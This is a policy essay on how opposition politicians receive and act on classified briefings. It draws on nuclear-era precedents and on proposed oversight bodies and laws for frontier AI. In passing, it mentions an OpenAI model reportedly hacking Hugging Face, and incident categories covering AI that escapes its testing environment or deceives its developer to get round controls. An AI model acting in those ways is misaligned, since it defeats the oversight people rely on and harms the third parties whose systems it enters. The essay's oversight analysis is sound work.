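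Poilievre kept to his position in June 2024, when NSICOP, the committee of cleared Canadian parliamentarians, reported that some politicians had knowingly or half-knowingly helped foreign states interfere in politics. Two cleared party leaders read the full version. Elizabeth May of the Greens said she was relieved and had found no list of disloyal MPs. Jagmeet Singh of the New Democratic Party said he was more alarmed than before. Their clearances did not stop them from commenting publicly, but neither could quote the evidence, so the public could not tell which of them had read it correctly.

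That October Justin Trudeau testified that he had seen the names of Conservatives involved in or vulnerable to foreign interference, and urged Poilievre to get a clearance to protect his party. Former intelligence officials made the same argument. Poilievre answered that Trudeau should publish the names, and that his own chief of staff had received classified briefings without hearing of any such Conservatives. He also turned down the intelligence service's offer to brief him on some threats without a full clearance. His office said he could have discussed the briefing only with a lawyer and acted on it only as the government allowed.

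On those terms he was right to call the briefing a gag. His objection to an ordinary clearance was weaker, because May and Singh had shown that a leader could still criticise the government afterwards. His refusal also left him less informed about foreign interference in his own party. In March 2025 the press reported that the intelligence service suspected Indian agents of helping his 2022 leadership campaign, and that it had not told him because he had no clearance. There was no evidence that he or his team had known of any such help. He could still publicly demand the names of compromised politicians, but without knowing them he could not remove any who belonged to his party.

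### What makes a briefing an effective check

The table compares the three briefings that took place.

| | Time before the decision | Expert help | Written dissent | A vote or a court | How the facts came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller, 2003 | None before the launch, some before later renewals | None | His letter to Cheney | No vote until 2006 | Newspaper report, 2005 |
| Pelosi, 2002 | None before the first use | None known | None known | None | Press, CIA records and a Senate study |
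| Healey, 2023 | Some, before the secret relocation scheme | None known | None known | A court case in which he took no part | The court lifted its order, 2025 |

The briefing did not visibly change the programme in any of these three cases. They can't prove much, especially as briefings that quietly succeed are likely to stay secret, but they suggest what was missing.

An objection is most useful before officials commit themselves, because afterwards they have a decision to defend. Late objections have a better chance when a programme needs regular renewal. The president had to reauthorise the surveillance programme repeatedly, and the lawyers forced their changes when a renewal was due. A politician who hears about a programme late should therefore ask when it next needs approval.

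Expert help matters because legal and technical errors are hard to spot from a summary. Even the attorney general certified the surveillance programme on the basis of a misleading description. Congress has a precedent for letting in an adviser, as officials have at times allowed the intelligence committees' staff directors into their most restricted briefings (Cumming, 2009, *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications*).

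A politician who wants to protect herself has a good reason to state her doubts precisely and date them, so Cheney's complaint that Rockefeller wrote to protect himself is a weak objection even if it is true. The executive should not hold the only copy of what she writes, given what happened to the CIA's record of its meeting with Pelosi.

A politician who sends a letter of dissent still needs a way to follow it up. *Minority Party Need Not Inquire* (Seideman, 2022) describes 2017 Justice Department guidance that the executive is obliged to answer only a chamber of Congress, a committee or subcommittee, or its chair. Under that guidance, a ranking member has no more right to a reply than any other member. *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress* (Rapallo, 2026) complains that Democrats arguing about how to respond to Trump's second administration have rarely been specific about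 which oversight tools they have. Before a politician accepts a briefing, she needs to know whether she can call a vote, withhold money or go to court. If she can do none of these, she has to rely on officials being willing to change their minds.

Eventual disclosure lets voters judge the government, as Colaresi suggests, and judge whether the opposition did anything with what it knew. Sagar objects that officials control the timing, so the terms of the briefing should state from the start which date or event will end the secrecy.

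### An opposition leader and a dangerous model

Suppose a British minister tells the leader of the opposition, on Privy Council terms, that the AI Security Institute has tested a new model and found that it exceeds a danger threshold for hacking. The developer plans to release it in ten days.

Ten days is enough time for the leader to object, but she first has to find out which decisions are still open. The institute relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, so the minister may have no power to stop the release. He could still ask the developer to delay it or strengthen its safeguards, and warn hospitals and banks to repair their systems. She should press him on those choices, which he may not have made yet.

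She also needs to know whether the result describes the version the public will use or one with its safeguards switched off, because a result from the second would be much less alarming. A cleared engineer could probably find this out from the test report in an afternoon, so she should agree to attend only if she can have one as an adviser.

If she is still worried, she should write to the minister before the release, say what she wants him to do, and ask a senior parliamentary official to keep a sealed copy. She can't outvote the government, but she can offer it her party's votes for an emergency law to delay the release, which might be worth more to the minister than any criticism. In the United States, an opposition politician who chairs a committee could also subpoena the developer's test results.

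An opposition politician who learns in a briefing that an unreleased model is good at hacking will want to warn the public. Before the release, a public warning could encourage thieves to try to steal the model. Once it is on sale, anyone can test what it does, and only specific unrepaired flaws and the details of the government's test still need protection. Her promise of silence should therefore end on the day of the release, except on those two subjects. She should also keep a dated note of everything she already knew from public sources, so that nobody can later accuse her of leaking it.

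One more condition would prevent a repeat of Bush's radio address by letting her publish her letter, with any operational secrets removed, if ministers mention in public that they briefed her.

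## How were opposition politicians told about the atomic bomb?

The Roosevelt administration told three senior Republicans about the atomic bomb in 1944, more than a year before the bombing of Hiroshima. No law required this, but officials needed Congress to approve more money than they could hide, and they wanted Republican leaders to stop their members from asking what it was for. The British government told its opposition very little when it built its own bomb a few years later.

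### The briefings of 1944

The Manhattan Project, the US Army's programme to build the bomb, at first used money that Congress had given the War Department for other purposes. General Leslie Groves, its director, told nobody about the bomb merely because of their rank or office, and that included members of Congress. By early 1944 officials expected to need at least $600 million for the next financial year, more than they could take from existing budgets. According to an official history, the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, President Roosevelt told them to brief the leaders of both parties in both chambers.

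On 18 February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, went to the office of Sam Rayburn, the Democratic Speaker of the House, with General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, and Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime scientific research. John McCormack, the majority leader, and Joseph Martin, the Republican minority leader, joined them. Stimson went through the project's history, its cost so far and its likely total cost. Bush explained the science and how destructive the weapon might be, and Marshall described its place in the plan for winning the war.

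The three congressmen promised their full support. *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry, 2010) quotes Groves's later description of the arrangement. Rayburn would learn in advance where the War Department had put the money in the spending bill, and would tell McCormack and Martin. All three would then tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee that they had discussed these items with Stimson and Marshall and that nobody should question the items.

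Four Senate leaders heard the same briefing in June: Alben Barkley, the Democratic majority leader; Wallace White, the Republican leader; Elmer Thomas, the chairman of the subcommittee that handled military spending; and Styles Bridges, its senior Republican. Marshall was out of town, so the War Department's budget officer took his place. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, adds that one senator was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and instructed not to tell even his staff where he was going. Thomas wrote in a memoir that he had never heard of nuclear fission before the meeting.

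Seven members of Congress now knew about the bomb, three of them from the opposition. None of them could judge whether it would work. Bush wrote in 1949 that Congress had paid for it because members trusted their leaders and the leaders trusted Stimson, a Republican in a Democratic president's cabinet. Martin, like Jay Rockefeller with the NSA's surveillance programme, first heard about the Manhattan Project after it had started. But Martin had more leverage than Rockefeller because the project still needed a vote on funding, which he could have contested. He instead used his influence to keep his colleagues quiet.

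### Republicans who kept asking

Some members of Congress outside the group noticed that a large project was under way. In June 1943 Harry Truman, then a Democratic senator investigating waste in defence spending, asked about a plant in Washington state. Stimson told him it was part of a secret project, and Truman dropped the matter. Officials were prepared to withhold information even from a member of the president's own party.

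Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, was more persistent. Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy, described his dealings with Engel in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945), dated 25 February. Patterson had recently asked a House subcommittee, in closed session, to let the department transfer more money to the project. He told its members that the work was secret, the president had ordered it and it had cost $1.2 billion so far. He declined to answer several other questions.

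On 24 February Patterson met Engel and two other Republican appropriators, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth. He told them that he did not know what the project was himself, but that eminent scientists and capable companies were in charge of it. Engel had heard rumours of extravagance and threatened to demand an investigation. Taber and Wigglesworth suggested showing Engel roughly how much the project had spent on land, roads, housing and factories. Patterson recommended that Stimson agree, because the House was due to debate the money within days, and warned him of "growing restlessness and impatience" among members who could learn nothing officially.

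Engel gave up his objections on the House floor in return for a promised visit. In May 1945 he, Taber and three Democratic appropriators spent two days at the project's plants in Tennessee. They came back satisfied that the government had spent the money well, according to the National Counterintelligence Center. Edmondson could not find Engel's own account of the trip, and she is cautious about some of Groves's claims about it.

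Most of the information Engel wanted was supervisory. Germany could have learned little about how to build a bomb from a rough total for housing and roads, and constituents had already told members of Congress a good deal about the sites, where some 120,000 people worked. Officials could probably have shown him the figures a year earlier.

Rayburn later told a historian that he had caught one of the seven briefed politicians talking to a reporter, who had apparently learned the secret. Rayburn told the reporter that a good American would not write about it, and the story did not appear. Wartime censorship would also have made it hard to publish. Far more damaging leaks came from inside the project, where Klaus Fuchs, a physicist, and David Greenglass, an army sergeant, passed information about the bomb to Soviet agents.

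### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

In September 1945 Arthur Vandenberg, an opposition senator and Michigan Republican, proposed a permanent way for Congress to oversee the bomb, through a joint committee of both chambers that would study atomic energy. The Senate agreed without debate, but President Truman's allies blocked the idea in the House. They preferred to leave the subject to existing committees, which Democrats controlled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*.

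The administration's bill would have given Congress very little role in the programme. When a congressman asked Groves whether the bill left Congress out except for appropriations, Groves said yes. A special Senate committee under Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, rewrote the bill. The resulting Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it.

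The Joint Committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and no party could hold more than five of the nine seats from either chamber. The minority could therefore expect at least eight of the 18 seats, however badly it had done at the last election. The committee had exclusive jurisdiction over nuclear bills and could send its own legislation to both chambers, which no other permanent joint committee in modern times could do. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", the wording that Congress later used for the intelligence committees. The committee's members also saw secret data that no other committee could see.

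The committee began work in circumstances much like those Democrats will face in January 2027. Republicans won both chambers in November 1946 while Truman, a Democrat, remained president, so Bourke Hickenlooper, an Iowa Republican, became chairman. In May 1947 Dean Acheson of the State Department told the committee in closed session about a 1943 agreement between Roosevelt and Winston Churchill that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Vandenberg and Hickenlooper were appalled that Britain had a veto and pressed the administration to end it. Britain gave it up in January 1948.

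This is a rare known case in which opposition politicians learned a secret in a briefing and got the policy changed without making the secret public. Vandenberg and Hickenlooper had more power than Rockefeller or Nancy Pelosi had when officials briefed them, because their party controlled the committee and the administration needed Republican votes for economic aid to Europe, which Britain badly wanted. They could also judge the veto without technical knowledge, which would be harder with the results of an AI test.

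Members with access to secrets could still criticise the programme in public. In 1949 Hickenlooper, whose party had lost its majority, accused the Atomic Energy Commission of "incredible mismanagement". The committee held hearings, and its Democratic majority cleared the commission.

### How the overseer became an advocate

Admirers credit the Joint Committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, with saving the first nuclear submarine from admirals who opposed it, and with most of the early progress in civilian nuclear power. In each case the committee was pushing officials to do more. McMahon was already doing this before the committee existed. Pry reports that at a hearing in December 1945, the navy told McMahon it planned to test what atomic bombs did to ships, and he urged it to start planning for atomic war at sea without waiting for the results.

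A committee that wants a programme to grow may still catch waste and delay, but is less likely to ask whether the programme is safe or necessary. By the 1970s critics objected that the Joint Committee was promoting nuclear power while overseeing its safety. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict, and in 1974 Congress divided its work between a regulator and a research agency. Congress abolished the Joint Committee too, on 20 September 1977 according to OpenJurist's *42 USC 2258*. The law, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, required officials to keep the ordinary committees responsible for nuclear matters fully informed instead.

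The committee's exclusive access also left other members of Congress dependent on it. One suggestion, according to the CIA's *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, was to rotate its membership so that more of Congress would know about the programme. The paper considered whether the CIA should have a similar overseer. Senator Mike Mansfield thought it should, because Congress and the public would have more confidence in an agency if they knew that trusted members were watching it. The paper objected that such a committee would have too few bills to keep it busy, so its staff would continually review the agency's plans and operations, though most people would regard that as the purpose of an oversight committee.

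Another proposal would have required the Joint Committee's members to report to their own chambers every year. Officials thought this unnecessary because the committee already held many public hearings, according to comments on the bill kept by the Ford Library. But other members could not learn much about the secret part of the programme from public hearings, and a yearly report with a classified annex would have helped them more.

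### The British bomb and Chevaline

In January 1947, six ministers in Clement Attlee's Labour government met and decided to build a British atomic bomb. Most of the cabinet did not know. Parliament got its first official hint in May 1948, when the defence minister, A. V. Alexander, said in answer to a Labour MP's question that all types of modern weapons, "including atomic weapons", were under development. He refused to say more because, he said, it would not be in the public interest.

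Churchill, by then leader of the opposition, knew a great deal about the wartime research because he had been prime minister at the time. He knew much less about what Labour had done since, and criticised the government for still having no bomb. When he returned to office in October 1951, he found that the weapon was almost ready to test and that Labour had spent about £100 million on it without telling Parliament. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British programme, describes his reaction as a mixture of admiration, envy and shock. Churchill continued the work, and Britain exploded its first atomic device on 3 October 1952.

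Labour's secrecy had therefore distorted the public argument. Voters heard the opposition attack a lack of progress that the government could have disproved, and nobody could debate whether the bomb was worth the money. A confidential briefing for Churchill would have prevented the mistaken attacks, but it would not have allowed a public debate about the cost.

The Chevaline project spanned more changes of government. It was a secret programme to help the warheads on Britain's Polaris submarine missiles get past the defences around Moscow. Edward Heath's Conservative government carried out much of the early work, and Labour continued it after taking office in 1974, although the party's manifesto that October renounced a new generation of nuclear weapons. Only a few ministers followed the project closely. The Conservative defence secretary Francis Pym disclosed it to the House of Commons in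 January 1980, when its estimated cost had reached £1 billion.

Many Labour MPs thus learned in opposition what their own leaders had done in government. Senior Conservatives had known about Chevaline from their time in office, but it is unclear how much Labour told them about the rising cost after 1974. In 1982 the Commons committee on public spending, chaired by an opposition MP, criticised the failure to inform Parliament, but most of the money had already been spent.

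Former ministers' knowledge is an unreliable substitute for briefings because it goes out of date, and this would happen much faster with AI than it did with missiles. A former technology minister who last saw a secret test report two years ago would have seen none on the models now on sale.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people across all kinds of mental work. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang reject the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), arguing that China would see such a project as an attempt to dominate it and might respond with sabotage. The choice of how to build AI also affects who would find out about it.

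The bomb needed so much public money that the administration had to tell someone in Congress about it. Private investors pay for most frontier AI, and the NSA's benchmark needed no new appropriation, so the funding pressure that led to Martin's briefing in Rayburn's office is absent. That pressure would return if Congress funded a government AI project, but otherwise a legal duty to notify would have to replace it.

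Martin also learned about the whole American programme in one meeting, because the government controlled it. An opposition leader who heard everything the NSA knew about one company's AI model would still know little about its competitors' work or about Chinese laboratories. She would need briefings from several agencies and companies. Martin's 1944 briefing remained useful until the end of the war, but one on AI might be out of date within months, so she would need new ones whenever an important model appeared.

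AI is also less secret than the bomb was. Officials in 1944 wanted to conceal that the project existed, but anyone can buy access to most leading AI models. Information about bomb design was legally secret from the moment someone produced it, even outside the government, and no such rule covers AI. The case for briefing only seven people is therefore weaker for AI, except on details such as unpatched flaws. Pry suggests that American politics may now be too partisan for leaders to keep such a big secret together. Edmondson is less sure, because in her experience senior members of the national security committees tend to be discreet.

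The Joint Committee would be hard to copy in full. Nuclear technology was new and the government owned the essential materials, so Congress could give one committee responsibility for all of it. AI is already part of medicine, banking, policing and schooling, and the committees for those subjects would not give it up. In 2004 the commission on the 11 September attacks recommended the Joint Committee as a model for overseeing intelligence, but neither chamber's reform bill adopted the idea. A joint committee limited to classified AI work would be more realistic. It could borrow the guaranteed minority seats and the right to information, but it would need some protection against becoming an advocate for the programmes it oversees. For example, it could leave spending on AI to other committees, so that its members had less to gain if the programmes grew.

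### When the opposition takes over

The nuclear comparison applies best to what happens after an election, because a new government inherits secret programmes even if nobody has told it about them. Truman learned almost nothing about the bomb as vice president. He became president on 12 April 1945, got a full briefing from Stimson on 25 April, and was responsible for decisions about the bomb's use that summer.

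In 1952 President Truman arranged for the CIA to brief both candidates to succeed him, Dwight Eisenhower and Adlai Stevenson. The United States tested its first hydrogen device on 1 November, three days before the election, but the Atomic Energy Commission told Eisenhower about the result only after he had won. He then had about ten weeks to consider it before taking office. A British prime minister usually takes over the day after an election. Opposition parties can meet senior civil servants beforehand, but those talks are mainly about the party's own plans.

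A new government would inherit less control over AI than Churchill did over the bomb. It would get the test results, the contracts and any secret rules about military use, but the models would still belong to the companies. Officials could stop using a model, or restrict its release if the law allowed, but they could not simply order the developer to change direction. New ministers would have to negotiate with companies that understood the existing arrangements far better than they did.

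American presidential nominees still receive intelligence briefings by custom. These mostly cover foreign threats and leave out the government's own secret operations. A nominee in 2028 could therefore be told about China's best AI models during the campaign but not learn how the NSA tests American models until after winning.

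## What cleared oversight roles have been proposed for frontier AI?

A cleared oversight role gives its holder access to classified material in order to check the executive, not to run its programmes. Most proposals for frontier AI adapt arrangements that Congress already uses to oversee covert action, public spending or surveillance. How much a role helps the opposition depends on who gets access, what they see, what they can do about it, and who can block or dismiss them.

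### Ashley Deeks's double black box

*The Double Black Box* (2025), by Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer, is named for two problems that make each other worse. Governments make national security decisions in secret, and the AI systems they now use in those decisions are often opaque even to their programmers. A senator who gets past the secrecy may still be unable to find out why a system picked a target, and the official briefing her may not know either. In her Just Security summary of the book, also titled *The Double Black Box*, Deeks adds that it will be harder to decide who is to blame for a bad decision if an algorithm contributed to it.

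Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center explains in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (2025) that members of Congress may not learn that officials used AI to write an important intelligence report, or that an autonomous system contributed to civilian deaths. They would then not know which events to investigate.

The book builds on *Secrecy Surrogates* (Deeks, 2020), which uses "surrogates" to mean those who check secret programmes on behalf of voters, who can't see them. Deeks names congressional committees, federal courts, and leakers or whistleblowers as the traditional surrogates, and finds that they provide only limited checks. She suggests that technology companies, states and localities, and foreign allies can provide further checks, because the government needs their expertise or cooperation and they can object to a plan without revealing it.

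These surrogates see what the government must share with them, and their main power is to withhold help. Deeks accepts that they can check officials only while the executive needs their cooperation. Anthropic lost its leverage when the Pentagon turned to its competitors. Patel doubts that AI companies will restrain the security agencies at all, because the companies want to sell to the agencies and could misrepresent how well their systems work.

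An AI company also has no duty to tell the opposition what it objected to. State officials are more promising surrogates for this purpose, because many are elected and belong to the party out of the White House.

### A congressional committee on AI

Deeks proposes a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence, with members from both chambers and a subcommittee on national security. With a permanent staff, the committee would serve as a kind of in-house think tank. The select committee that Hakeem Jeffries plans would include only House members.

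Both committees would include members of both parties, but the opposition's position on each could be very different. The House can create a select committee by a simple majority, and the Speaker could refuse the other party's nominees, as Kevin McCarthy did in 2023. The committee would lapse in January 2029 unless the next House renewed it. It could hold hearings and, if the House allowed, issue subpoenas, but select committees usually can't send bills to the floor.

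A joint committee would be harder to set up. The two chambers could create one by concurrent resolution, which the president doesn't sign, but the Senate minority could filibuster it, and the Democrats' 56 seats are four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. A concurrent resolution also couldn't oblige officials to tell the committee anything. That would take a statute, which Trump could veto. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a statutory right to information and guaranteed seats for the minority. A new committee without both would depend on the goodwill of the administration and the majority.

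Even a well-informed committee could ask few hard questions. Deeks warns that Congress may have little interest in restraining military AI because both parties see it as the key to winning a contest with China. A bipartisan committee would be a weak check on military AI if its members were all enthusiasts for it.

### Notice when something dangerous happens

Deeks's most ambitious proposal is a framework statute for high-risk national security AI, modelled on the covert action law. If Congress followed that model closely, the president would have to approve each high-risk use in writing, and the intelligence committees would normally hear about it beforehand. If Congress can't agree on that, she wants it to at least require reports on how agencies use AI. She points to existing duties such as notices of offensive cyber operations and 48-hour reports on the use of force.

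Patel objects that these models assume separate, identifiable actions. A covert operation or an air strike starts on a particular day, whereas an AI system that helps commanders may run around the clock and produce thousands of recommendations. It isn't obvious which recommendations Congress should hear about, or whether members should see the training data, an inventory of systems, or simulations of how those systems behave. She also asks whether members and their staff could evaluate that information.

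Her objection is a good one for battlefield systems but matters less for model testing. The NSA director's designation of a covered frontier model is a single decision with a date. A statute could require him to tell both intelligence committees within a week which model he has designated, whether the testers had switched off its safeguards, and what he has asked the developer to do. For systems that are always running, Congress could require notice of changes, such as the first use in lethal decisions or the replacement of a model.

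A capability trigger also has a weakness, because the official who sets the threshold controls how often Congress is notified. If the NSA set the threshold very high, it would designate few models and send few notices. Congress could guard against this by also asking for a yearly count of the models tested and of those that came close to the threshold.

If an incident is the trigger, it is difficult to decide when the reporting deadline should start running. In September 2026, ten House members from both parties wrote to their leaders asking for legislation on AI oversight. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, they pointed out that OpenAI had not known for roughly a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. A developer required to report within 72 hours of discovering an incident could have reported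 that break-in about ten days after it happened and still met the deadline. A law that counted from the event would punish companies for not knowing about it, but it could require them to keep logs and explain any delay.

### A summary the opposition can quote

The five senators who wrote to the administration in August asked for an unclassified answer with a classified annex. A member who has read both parts can judge whether the public part is fair, but she can't correct it in public. The executive also decides what goes into the annex.

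Congress has already limited that discretion in one area. It requires officials to review important opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance in secret, and to declassify what they can. Patel credits the released opinions with showing the public how some surveillance programmes worked and whether agencies had followed the rules. Their release suggests the government can disclose more about national security AI than people commonly assume. Congress could order a similar review of the NSA's designations, perhaps six months after each one, when the model would usually be on sale.

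A duty of this kind needs to be in a statute. President Biden's 2024 memorandum on national security AI required agencies to list their high-impact systems every year, and Patel suggested publishing summaries of the lists. The memorandum also required yearly reports from agencies' AI oversight staff, with public versions where practicable. Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026. In *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) describe Biden's memorandum as centred on civil rights and privacy safeguards, and its replacement as speeding up adoption.

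### Technical staff for both parties

A member of Congress who receives a notice or an annex still has to understand it. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* observes that engineers build values into an algorithm when they choose which outcomes it should favour, and that officials who know little about the technology are less able to test those choices.

In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave it technical experts of its own. The office's governing board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. Because neither party could direct the office's work alone, both could use its reports. Congress stopped funding it in 1995, after Republicans had won control of both chambers. A shared office is therefore fair to the minority, but a new majority can close it.

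The alternative is to give each party its own cleared specialists on the intelligence and defence committees. They would read what their members may read, question testers directly, and advise members on what to ask next. The ranking member would hire and dismiss the minority's specialists. House rules leave requests for committee staff clearances to the chair, so the ranking member would also need the right to make them. Officials could still block a specialist by refusing a clearance or taking a year to decide. A law that set a deadline for decisions and required written reasons for any refusal would make that harder.

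A rule on minority staff would at first help Republicans, the president's party. They would still have some use for it, since the administration doesn't tell them everything, and Democrats would benefit if they lost a chamber in 2028. To survive changes of control, a rule has to protect both parties.

### What the bills of 2026 would tell Congress

Senator Warner published a package of AI bills on 21 July 2026, most of which deals with jobs, data centres and consumer protection. One bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, for secret testing at least 21 days before the model's release. A developer that didn't comply would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* that developers could release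 a model without the government's approval and without fixing what the NSA found.

The bill would also create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board in the Commerce Department, with Top Secret clearances for its members. The board would design ways to judge which abilities make a model dangerous. The commerce and treasury secretaries and the heads of the NSA, CISA and the standards institute that houses the testing centre would each choose at least one member. The commerce secretary would also choose the outside experts, and could remove a member by deciding that they should not see classified information. Nobody in Congress would choose any members, so the board would serve the executive even though a leading member of the opposition proposed it.

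Warner's bill contains duties to inform Congress, but none covers test results. Officials would have to report to eight committees on whether the government's procedure for deciding when to disclose software flaws can handle flaws in AI systems. The Director of National Intelligence would tell the intelligence committees how many software flaws AI systems are finding. Those committees would also get a report on a pilot scheme for sharing intelligence with AI developers, including a list of the companies taking part. That report would be unclassified, with a classified annex if needed, but it might not arrive until almost three years after the scheme began. Democrats would therefore not learn that a model had failed the NSA's tests unless the general duty to inform the intelligence committees covered such failures.

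Incident reporting under the bill would be voluntary. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) compares it to the system airline staff use to report near misses. The standards institute would publish the incidents in an anonymised database, so opposition politicians would see the same version as everyone else.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would require developers to report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists these as theft of a model's weights or unauthorised access to them, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls. Under the interpretation in a forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, developers would have 72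 hours to report any model that breaks out of its testing environment.

Those reports would go to a new under secretary of commerce, appointed by the commerce secretary. Congress would receive a copy of any emergency order restricting a model, plus a report every six months on the use of that power. Congress might not find out if the secretary received a warning and decided not to act, because there would be no order to send and the six-monthly report might not mention the decision.

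Under the FRONTIER Act, the opposition would have a better source of information in state attorneys general, who could opt in to receive incident reports and developers' audit reports. They could also sue developers for violations. Most states elect their attorney general, and both parties hold many of these posts. A Democratic attorney general could learn of an escaped model from a legally required report even if Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee heard nothing. However, the bill would limit how states could act on this information by stopping them from imposing their own new rules on catastrophic risk.

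None of this was law by the end of November. Warner's bill, S. 5061, went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day he introduced it (PolicySoup, *S. 5061 (119th) Legislative Design*). He introduced another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*). On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). In July the House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212. That bill would set up AI incident reporting across the Pentagon and protect whistleblowers, who could tell the defence committees what official notices leave out (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).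 Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Auditors, inspectors and boards

Several proposals would give oversight to people who are not politicians. The table compares the existing bodies with the new ones proposed in bills and by companies.

| Role | What they see | What they can do | Who can block or dismiss them |
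|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general of the intelligence community | The intelligence agencies' records and staff | Investigate, and report to both intelligence committees | The Director of National Intelligence can stop an inquiry, and the president can remove the inspector |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Most federal programmes, but less of intelligence work | Audit at the request of committee leaders from either party, and publish | Only Congress can remove its head, but agencies can resist |
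| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Counter-terrorism programmes, including classified ones | Review, advise and report to Congress | The president nominates members and has removed some |
| Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Board | Threat information and other classified material it needs | Design tests and recommend good practice | The commerce secretary |
| Auditors under the FRONTIER Act | A developer's unredacted records | Warn the commerce secretary of imminent danger | The developer hires them and the Commerce Department licenses them |
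| Evaluators whom a company invites in | Whatever the company allows | Advise the company, and publish if it agrees | The company |

An inspector general works inside the executive but also reports to Congress, where members of both parties on the intelligence committees see the reports. Inspectors can therefore alert the opposition to information the executive is withholding, but they may be dismissed afterwards. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence at first withheld a whistleblower's complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the committees knew it existed because the inspector general, Michael Atkinson, told them. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020. In January 2025 he dismissed about 17 other inspectors general. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress notice and reasons, but did not reinstate them.

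The GAO is better protected, because its head serves a 15-year term and the president can't dismiss him. It also treats requests from ranking members much like requests from chairs, which is how Maggie Hassan got its tests of public chatbots while in the minority. Its powers are weaker over intelligence. It can normally go to court to obtain an agency's records, but not if the president has designated the activity as foreign intelligence or counter-intelligence. If the administration classed the NSA's benchmark that way, auditors could see only what the agency agreed to show them. An amendment explicitly allowing the GAO to audit the benchmark would solve this without creating a new body.

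Deeks suggests an expert board for national security AI, possibly modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. On paper, that board gives the opposition a stronger place than any other body outside Congress. At most three of its five members may belong to one party, and the president must consult the other party's leaders in Congress before choosing that party's members. But in January 2025 Trump removed all three Democrats, which left the board without a quorum. One of them, Edward Felten, is a computer scientist, so the board also lost expertise it would need to oversee AI. The board's mandate covers counter-terrorism, and Patel thinks Congress would have to greatly expand its mission and resources before it could check national security AI. A new board on the same model would also need members the president could not dismiss at will, and it's doubtful that the courts would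 allow that.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have promoted outside evaluators who check their companies' safety practices. An evaluator inside a company can watch a model during development and talk to the people training it, which a government tester with 30 days' access before release can't do. But the companies can limit what evaluators see and can end the arrangement, as the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* points out.

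The FRONTIER Act would remove some of that control. It would require the largest developers to retain a licensed auditor who could see unredacted material at any time. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The GAO would report every year to two congressional committees on whether the auditors remained independent of the AI industry. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected to a bipartisan bill with auditors of this kind because it could put trade secrets and private records at risk (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). That risk is a reason to restrict who sees the records, but companies already let their accountants see many of their secrets.

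The auditor would warn only the secretary, which is a problem for the opposition. It would help if the auditor also sent the referral to the chairs and ranking members of the two committees that receive the GAO's reports. The auditor would need to keep the referral secret until the secretary had decided, but the committees would then know what he had decided about.

In July the White House was reportedly studying a looser arrangement, a watchdog modelled on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, who leads the administration's Super Intelligence Force, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Developers would know what the organisation found, and Clayton presumably would too. Nothing so far gives opposition politicians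 a place in it, although from January a House committee could subpoena its records.

### The testing centre's independence

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI, shows how an expert body can lose its independence without a change in the law. It began in 2023 as a civilian institute that tested models and could publish what it found. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June 2026 officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to stop publishing its assessments while the administration put Executive Order 14409 into effect. They also had it take down an announcement of work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The centre was still not publishing its assessments in November.

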